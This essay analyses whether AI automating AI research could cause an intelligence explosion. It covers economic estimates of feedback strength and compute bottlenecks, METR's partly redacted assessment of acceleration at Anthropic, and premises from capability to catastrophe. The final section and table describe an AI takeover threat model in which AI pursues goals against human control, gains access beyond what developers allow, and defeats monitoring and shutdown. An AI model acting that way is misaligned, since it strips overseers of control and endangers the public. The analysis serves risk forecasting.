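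An r below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but it still allows a few years of extremely fast change, because automation would also bring a one-off jump in effort. Suppose software used to double in efficiency once a year, automation makes it improve eight times as fast at first, and r is 0.83. Software then doubles between five and six times in the first year. The pace falls back to its old level only after 15 doublings, when software is about 33,000 times as efficient as at the start.

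### Where the infinity comes from

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out a version of this feedback for computer hardware in 1985 (retold in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). If AI took over the labour behind Moore's law, each doubling of computer speed would double the speed of the researchers and halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and computing speed would become infinite after four years.

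The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the machines need not speed up exponentially to reach infinite speed in a finite time. If the first generation takes two years, the second works four times as fast as the first, the third nine times as fast and so on, the whole series still ends after 3.3 years. If the later generations are only two, three and four times as fast as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so the machines never reach infinite speed. According to Ord, even Kurzweil thought infinite knowledge was hard to explain in a finite world, and preferred a formula that grows faster than an exponential but never reaches infinity.

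Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, attributes the infinity to the usual equations treating improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time. If no round can take less than a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and 12 finite improvements add up to a finite one. Reaching infinity in a finite time requires infinitely many rounds, so their length would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite.

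Growth can be much faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If each round squared the previous value, a quantity that started at 2 would pass four billion after five rounds. Shrinking doubling times are therefore a weaker sign that growth will become infinite than they seem. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, its doubling time keeps shrinking, but the measure always stays finite.

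Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. A new way of making chips takes decades to develop, and a better training method takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but that would soon stop helping if the model itself stayed the same. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while machines take over from people, then become exponential again at a faster rate once generations are as short as they can be, and level off as software approaches some limit.

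Some measures of progress can also become infinite while an AI system's abilities remain limited. If a system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like METR's, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

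### Estimates of the feedback strength

The economic models of the past two years mostly hold the number of chips constant, because chip factories take years to build. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the pace of software improvement with the growth of research inputs and concludes that the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns even without additional chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents this estimate alongside others, including those by Erdil and colleagues for chess and by Ho and Whitfill for language models and computer vision.

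| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several fields of computing (Eth and Davidson) | None given | 1–4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above the threshold of 1, but nearly every range has 1 inside it or at its edge. The estimates also differ between fields, and nobody knows whether improving a modern AI system is more like improving a chess program or improving image recognition.

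*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates what happens after an AI company fully automates its research, replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems that are each as capable as the person and 30 times as fast. The model has three inputs: the initial speed-up in software progress (a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8), the feedback strength r (0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2), and how much further software can improve before it reaches a ceiling (6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). As software approaches the ceiling, r falls to zero, so growth does not become infinite.

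Davidson and Houlden drew these numbers at random many times. In about 60% of the simulations, AI made at least three years' worth of progress, measured at the recent pace, within one year. In about 20%, it made at least ten years' worth. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. By their rough comparison, the model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

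Most of the three-year result comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so eight years of software progress count as four years of AI progress. An eightfold speed-up therefore produces four years' worth of AI progress in the first year, even with r at exactly 1 and no further acceleration. The feedback strength and the ceiling matter more for the ten-year result. The initial jump is also harder to check against history than r. Davidson and Houlden estimated the jump from surveys of AI researchers, a list of things automated researchers could do and a simple economic formula.

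### The loop while people still do part of the work

All these figures are for a world in which AI has taken over the research. Nine economists, most of them at universities, asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), divides the feedback into three links: more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. A link's strength is the percentage change in its output when its input changes by 1%. If the product of the three strengths is more than 1, progress accelerates without additional staff or chips.

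The condition holds if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reported gains among AI engineers that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents came out, roughly 60% of the required 15%. They add that the figure has been rising and that a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future remains possible.

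A 9% estimate for today is compatible with r above 1 after full automation. While people still hold some of the jobs, better software adds to only part of the workforce, so the loop is weaker than it would be after full automation. But in a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration behind this estimate "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link from capability to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain.

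Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency would only double. Progress would surge and then stall unless AI could improve the other process too. Something similar happens where little room for improvement remains, for example if the code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of what the hardware allows.

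An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI may become extremely good at optimising algorithms, which is enough to keep the loop going, without improving at work where results are hard to check. This matters for forecasts of catastrophe because an AI system could speed up its successors' training for years and still be poor at running a company or deceiving an intelligence service.

Over a longer period, revenue creates another feedback loop. More capable AI models earn more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through software, but it makes forecasts that assume a constant number of chips less realistic the more years they cover.

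### Capability and efficiency

The standard model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency, which is the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks.

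Acceleration requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability, and in the long run the lower return determines the pace. Efficiency gains alone let a company run more AI researchers, but the tasks that AI cannot do still limit progress. If only capability improves, the number of AI researchers stays the same and a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli's efficiency return is the same quantity as r, except that it concerns the cost of running models instead of training them. His four pooled estimates imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the continuous growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of staff (0.86) gives a return of 1.07.

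Estimating the capability return takes more steps. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days in the data since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. If the time people need for research tasks varies as it does for METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the threshold.

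To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from plausible ranges. An intelligence explosion followed in 49% of them. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. In 7%, efficiency improved fast enough but capability did not, and in the remaining 7% neither did. The 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion.

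Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Tadepalli pools four estimates of this rate, which differ more than tenfold. The one he trusts most is based on falling prices for openly available models and would give a return of 1.36 if used alone. Another includes only improvements that help at every scale of computing and would give 0.10.

By contrast, learning the exact growth rate of the time horizon would resolve almost none of the uncertainty about whether an explosion would follow, at least in this model, even though that trend gets the most attention in this debate. METR's November figure of 3.6 months would raise the capability return from 3.45 to about 4.1, but efficiency would still set the limit.

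The model has serious gaps, which Tadepalli acknowledges. It leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and some of its growth rates come from different periods. It represents an AI's ability to judge research directions better than any person only as greater efficiency, so it may understate what superhuman judgment could add. It also excludes the case Eth and Davidson study, in which AI takes over every task.

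### Ideas that get harder to find

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the best-known philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will improve itself until it exceeds people by several orders of magnitude, and argues that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence. One of his main reasons for doubt is that research gets less productive as a field matures. For example, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

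Thorstad's example from computing is Moore's law. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace by spending far more on research. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because once the easy discoveries in a subject have been made, the remaining ones are hard for any researcher.

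The economic models already include this as β. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and Thorstad's own example suggests that they may not. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled 21.5 times. Research productivity fell 18-fold while the pace stayed constant, so research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5, which is well above the threshold even though transistors are the textbook case of diminishing returns.

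Falling research productivity therefore does not prove that r is below 1. This does not make a chip explosion likely, since chip research also needs factories and equipment that AI labour cannot replace.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more direct reply in 2010. He argued that an increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If AI is 10% better than its designers, it can build a successor at least 10% better than itself, and so on. He supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

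Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. He responds similarly to Nick Bostrom, who expected rapid gains once AI reached human level, for instance from giving it far more to read. Thorstad grants that such gains are plausible but sees no reason why they would continue for long.

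Thorstad is right about Turing, and the recent estimates of r are much better evidence because they come from decades of data in several fields. But they share a weakness with Chalmers's argument, because they describe only a limited stretch of past progress, most of it made by people. Ord notes that the returns over any finite period cannot show whether a process will explode, because the returns may change later. The estimates can support a forecast of the next several doublings but are weak evidence about the twentieth.

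### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's next reason for doubt is that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole is only ten times as fast. He also lists limits that no algorithm can remove, such as heat, the size of atoms, and the cost of building chip factories, and adds Thompson's finding about computing power and performance.

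These arguments are good ones against unlimited growth, but they are weaker against a forecast for the next few years, because a tenfold speed-up is already more than the median of eight that Davidson and Houlden assume. A physical limit likewise matters only if it is close. Their range for how much improvement is possible before reaching that limit starts at a millionfold. They base the range partly on a comparison with how efficiently people learn and partly on guesses about what might be possible beyond that, and they call it a massive uncertainty. If only a hundredfold improvement were possible, the explosion they describe would end soon after it began.

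The argument therefore needs more evidence for a stronger conclusion. Thorstad demands extraordinary evidence for the claim that AI will be as far above people as people are above mice. Christiano's warning requires only the smaller claim that three years of progress will happen in one year.

### Whether experiments would hold research back

The most concrete bottleneck is computing power. Researchers test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million AI systems doing research might achieve little without chips to run experiments on.

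Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Above 1, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose AI labour and experiments are equally important at the start, and labour then grows a thousandfold while the chips available for experiments stay the same.

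| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, effort can at most double, even with infinitely many AI researchers, so an explosion that depends on more labour is impossible. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1 and call the assumption important.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company hires more researchers when computing power becomes expensive compared with salaries, researchers can replace computing power to some extent. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the standard formula to the data and got different answers. Tadepalli reports that the estimates range from fixed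 proportions to easy substitution. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which describes the findings as inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson accept that experiments require a lot of compute and that training a new model from scratch takes months, but they see possible ways around both problems. The simplest is that more efficient software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a better method halves the compute needed for a training run, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so the number of experiments grows along with the number of researchers.

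This works as long as small experiments show what will help in large models. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, one of Tadepalli's sources, suggests that they often may not. Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attribute a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for improvements that help models of every size. If the most valuable ideas show their benefit only in very large training runs, researchers with a fixed stock of chips can test few of them.

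Experiments also affect the estimates of r, because the usual method attributes all past progress to researchers, although their computing power was growing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models and that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If the chips available for experiments grew at that rate, total research effort grew almost threefold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and Tadepalli's 1.07 becomes 0.85. Once the number of chips is constant, doubling software doubles only the labour, which has a weight of one third, so r drops to about 0.3.

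That is a rough calculation with an elasticity of 1 and no allowance for cheaper experiments. Davidson and Houlden also adjust for experiments, but they allow for AI that becomes smarter over time as well, and get a median of 1.2. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about these two corrections, one of which raises the estimate while the other lowers it, and there is no solid data for either.

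### The numbers that decide the matter

| Parameter | What it decides | What researchers know |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback strength (r) | Whether automated research speeds up or slows down | Published estimates run from about 0.4 to 4 |
| Elasticity of substitution between AI labour and experiments | Whether a shortage of chips caps the speed of research | Anything from fixed proportions to easy substitution |
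| Initial speed-up from full automation | How much happens in the first year | 2-fold to 32-fold, mostly from surveys and judgment |
| Distance to the ceiling | How long an acceleration can last | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, partly guesswork |
| Shortest possible generation time | When acceleration gives way to a steady exponential | From seconds to decades, depending on what AI is improving |

AI companies could narrow several of these ranges from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing power they used to train each model since 2024, how many of their staff do research, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders have estimated some of these figures, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI on their own research, which is the size of the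 automated workforce.

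## Looking for the feedback inside AI companies

Most of the evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is in the private records of a few companies. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's records and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to judge the conclusion largely without it.

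### What would count as evidence

A company can use AI for nearly all its work without building better models any sooner. To find a speed-up, an investigator has to measure how fast successive models improve and subtract the improvement that extra money, staff and computing power would have brought anyway. The remainder includes AI's contribution, but also the effects of lucky discoveries, new training methods and measurement errors.

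The speed-up also has to last. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and one year they gain 30. That year alone can't show whether the company had a single breakthrough worth 15 points, whether its pace has doubled for good, or whether better models will keep speeding up research. After a second year, the total gain would be 45 points in the first case, 60 in the second, and 90 in the third if the pace doubled again.

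Progress can also accelerate without AI systems doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Companies had started to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, which is enough to explain the acceleration.

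Anthropic's safety policy includes such a test, a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" that Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

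### What METR examined and found

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

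thezvi, the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, staff numbers, training compute, the amount of code that employees wrote and the company's spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small number of items as too sensitive.

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

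Much of the public evidence for a lasting change comes from models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Someone who looks only at released models can argue, as Mowshowitz concedes, that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, and the newest internal models raised it to 1.9.

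### How much of the speed-up METR attributes to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. If the pace has instead risen by a factor of 1.3 or 3, the ends of METR's range, the same share would mean that AI multiplies it by about 1.2 or 2.1.

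80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast on AI risk, points out that the acceleration began around October 2025, just as Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. This timing is weaker evidence of feedback than it first appears, because a new model takes months to develop, and agents that became useful in October can't have done much for models that were nearly finished by then. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

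Anthropic's researchers still mainly use Claude as an assistant. They told METR that AI helps people do research faster but makes few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the finding by writing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

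METR also looked for anything that would stop progress in the next twelve months, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or the compute used for training and experiments. If that is right, the most concrete objection to an intelligence explosion, that there won't be enough chips for experiments, won't apply for at least a year. However, METR changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

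### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and publish its conclusions freely. In its opening statement, METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish added that the details were commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

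METR has said that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't check the argument for the 80% figure. They also can't check the finding that no bottleneck is in sight, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

There are still reasons to trust METR. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. METR was also open about its doubts. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the team. It is reasonable to treat the twofold figure as the opinion of informed and fairly independent experts, but others haven't yet been able to reproduce it.

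### Catching up, or a single jump

When METR included models from all developers rather than only Anthropic's, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR considered two explanations for the difference, which 80,000 Hours summarises. Anthropic may have sped up because it was catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Or competitors may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make progress across the industry before October 2025 look faster than it was. In that case, Anthropic's own record would be the better guide.

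METR did not publicly settle the matter. It also acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. Tadepalli tested the result with public data and, according to 80,000 Hours, expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced.

Toby Ord suspects a one-off jump, because Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models and such runs usually bring a sudden gain. When he allows for the jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. His explanation is compatible with METR's finding about training compute if compute grew at its usual average pace but in large steps, one of which came just after the date at which METR divides the data.

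The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace matches the data quite well. He agrees that METR has rebutted the idea of a jump alone. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic left in. He may be right, but outsiders can't check this.

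### Benchmarks that exaggerate

The index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to grade. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, mentions two ways this could happen: models may be close to the maximum benchmark scores, or developers may be optimising for those scores.

Scores near the top of a benchmark can distort an index of this kind. On a logistic scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so a few extra correct answers, or a few mistakes in the answer key, can look like a large gain in ability. METR repeated its analysis with different sets of benchmarks, and 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version still gave a figure of around two.

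Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Mythos looked like about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates for Epoch's index put it on the existing trend. He found no clear explanation for the difference, which matters because Anthropic's line bends at Mythos.

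Benchmarks can also hide progress. METR points out that AI's math scores have hardly accelerated, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### Faster spending

Other sceptics attribute most of the speed-up to spending. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, reports that some researchers at Anthropic's competitors questioned the rigour of the study, or thought that Anthropic's capabilities were growing because its spending on computing power was growing even faster.

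The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a more detailed case, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises. They accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

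METR answered part of this by ruling out faster growth in training compute. That measure leaves out what companies spend on computing power for experiments and on running AI agents. METR saw data on agent spending and computing power, but the public can't see how it weighed them. 80,000 Hours says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

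The spending explanation and the AI explanation overlap, because a company has to pay for the computing power its AI agents run on. If Anthropic speeds up its research by spending four times as much on agents, the agents caused the speed-up and the extra spending made it possible. Garicano and Imas add a reason to ask how long the speed-up can continue. If a company has to quadruple its research budget each time it doubles its pace, a budget of $10 billion a year rises to $40 billion for the first doubling, $160 billion for the second and $640 billion for the third, which few companies could afford.

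Their finding doesn't rule out an explosion, though. In the chip industry, research became much less productive while its feedback strength stayed well above 1.

### Davidson's three stages

Tom Davidson co-wrote two of the main models of a software intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he writes that METR's findings strongly increased his expectation that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately increased his expectation that progress will keep accelerating after that.

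The case for earlier automation is that AI is already much better at research than he had realised, and it is improving faster.

To judge whether an intelligence explosion has become more likely, Davidson divides the feedback into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply about each.

| Stage | Question | How far Davidson's view has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to labour | How much more research labour does a better model provide? | Much stronger than he thought |
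| Labour to research effort | Does more labour help if computing power for experiments doesn't grow faster too? | Stronger, but computing power could still become a bottleneck |
| Research effort to capability | How much better do models get when research effort rises? | A little stronger |

The evidence is most direct for the stage from capability to labour, because a moderate rise in capability was followed by a large rise in the useful work AI did.

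Davidson argues that the speed-up rules out the strictest view of how compute bottlenecks limit the step from labour to research effort. If labour and experiments were useful only in fixed proportions, extra AI labour would have achieved almost nothing, because computing power didn't grow any faster than before. Compute might still become a bottleneck later, when researchers have many more ideas than they can test. He also worries that many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, which companies couldn't do if compute stopped growing.

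METR's figures allow a rough test of how tight the bottleneck is. If, as Davidson and Houlden assume, software and computing power each used to provide half of all progress, and computing power's contribution is unchanged, then software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Without AI's help, overall progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, which corresponds to software improving 1.4 times as fast. On these figures, AI multiplied the pace of software progress by about 2.1 (3 divided by 1.4). With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and labour and experiments equally important at the start, unlimited labour could at most double that pace. METR's central estimate implies slightly more than this limit, but the low end of its range implies a multiple of only 1.4, so a serious bottleneck is still possible.

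The evidence on the stage from research effort to capability depends on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Some recent progress was easier to make than expected, for example because reinforcement learning worked well. As Davidson points out, anyone who accepts that progress is faster has to raise their estimate of at least one stage. People who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should therefore conclude that research effort produces more capability than they thought.

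He thinks the question "still could go either way". In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. METR's findings count against that estimate to the extent that AI caused the speed-up, but they don't show that the feedback is now strong enough. Davidson also says that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he doubts that people could cope with that pace.

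### Anthropic's measurements of itself

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work largely from start to finish under human supervision. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. 80,000 Hours cites the rise as evidence that AI's role in research is growing.

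The index measures who does the work, while METR's estimate measures how fast the models improve, so one can't simply be used to confirm the other. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took people as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would also have to help a great deal with the work that people lead, and Anthropic's staff told METR that it does.

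The share can also rise without AI replacing anyone. If researchers lead 100 projects and Claude adds 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have tried, Claude leads 26% of the total while people do as much as before. Those extra projects may be very valuable or nearly worthless. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so a change in those models could look like a change in the research.

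Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, which projects that Claude will lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The two published figures fit very different dates, depending on the curve drawn through them. If the February share was 1%, a straight line reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% passes 90% in early 2027. Neither calculation allows for the possibility that the remaining work is harder to automate. OpenAI's agents, for example, still fail at more than half of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

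The amount of code is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, an eightfold increase means coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

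Employees' own estimates are higher still. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't an equal gain for the company. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, the company would only double its pace. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

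Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI and have its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. According to the post, a gain of that size is very unlikely.

Self-measurement is most useful when a company applies the same method every month and lets outsiders inspect it. Anthropic's reporting on its own threshold shows the weaknesses of self-measurement. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, called it more likely too high than too low, and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.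 METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement error, but Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time it crosses the threshold, which gives it a reason to report a lower number. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to report a higher one. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, a later filing said the company had crossed the threshold.

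### Data that would separate the explanations

McCandlish has said Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. The table lists what each explanation predicts and which data would test it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research | The pace rises further as models improve, most of all in teams that rely on AI heavily | Progress by team and month, alongside the AI labour each team used |
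| Anthropic was catching up | Its pace falls back once it leads, and the frontier as a whole speeds up much less | Scores on one index for all leading developers, including unreleased models |
| Mythos brought a one-off jump | Later models of the same size improve at the old pace | Scores and training compute for several successive models of one size |
| Spending grew faster | Progress slows when budgets stop accelerating | Quarterly spending on staff, experiments, training and AI agents |
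| Benchmarks exaggerate | Work that is hard to grade improves much more slowly | Experts' ratings of research from different dates, made without knowing the date |

An experiment would provide stronger evidence of causation than any of these records. Anthropic could give some randomly chosen research teams its newest model a month later than the others, then compare how much each group improves training. If the teams that waited did almost as well, AI would be contributing much less than METR thinks. If they fell far behind, the case for the stage from capability to labour would no longer depend on employees' impressions. The experiment would slow some of the company's own research, and it might still not detect delays that appear only when all the teams compete for the same chips.

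## Getting from capability to catastrophe

If AI progress has doubled its pace, time horizons and index scores will rise faster, but no capability curve measures harm. METR plots hours of skilled human work, Epoch plots index points, and Moore plotted components per chip. The harm a model can do depends partly on what it can access, which its time horizon doesn't reflect. A model that can do a week of programming is harmless on a computer with no network connection but could be very dangerous with an administrator's password to a power grid.

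### What a forecast has to add to the curve

A forecaster needs four more premises to conclude that AI capability will lead to catastrophe. Some AI systems must pursue harmful ends, or people must use them for such ends. Those systems or people must have access to the means of large-scale damage, such as computer networks, money, weapons or followers. The safeguards against them must fail. And people must have too little time to notice and correct their mistakes before the damage becomes irreversible.

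| Premise | In an AI takeover | In misuse by people | Effect of rising capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ends | Training produces goals that conflict with human control | Some people already have them | Disputed for AI systems, none for people |
| Access to means | AI systems get hold of more than their developers allow | Attackers need a capable model and whatever else the plan requires | Lowers barriers of knowledge more than physical ones |
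| Safeguards fail | Monitoring, security and shutdown do not work | Model refusals, policing and physical security do not work | Helps both attackers and defenders |
| Too little time | Control is lost before anyone reacts | The damage is done before anyone reacts | Depends on the speed of the rise more than its level |

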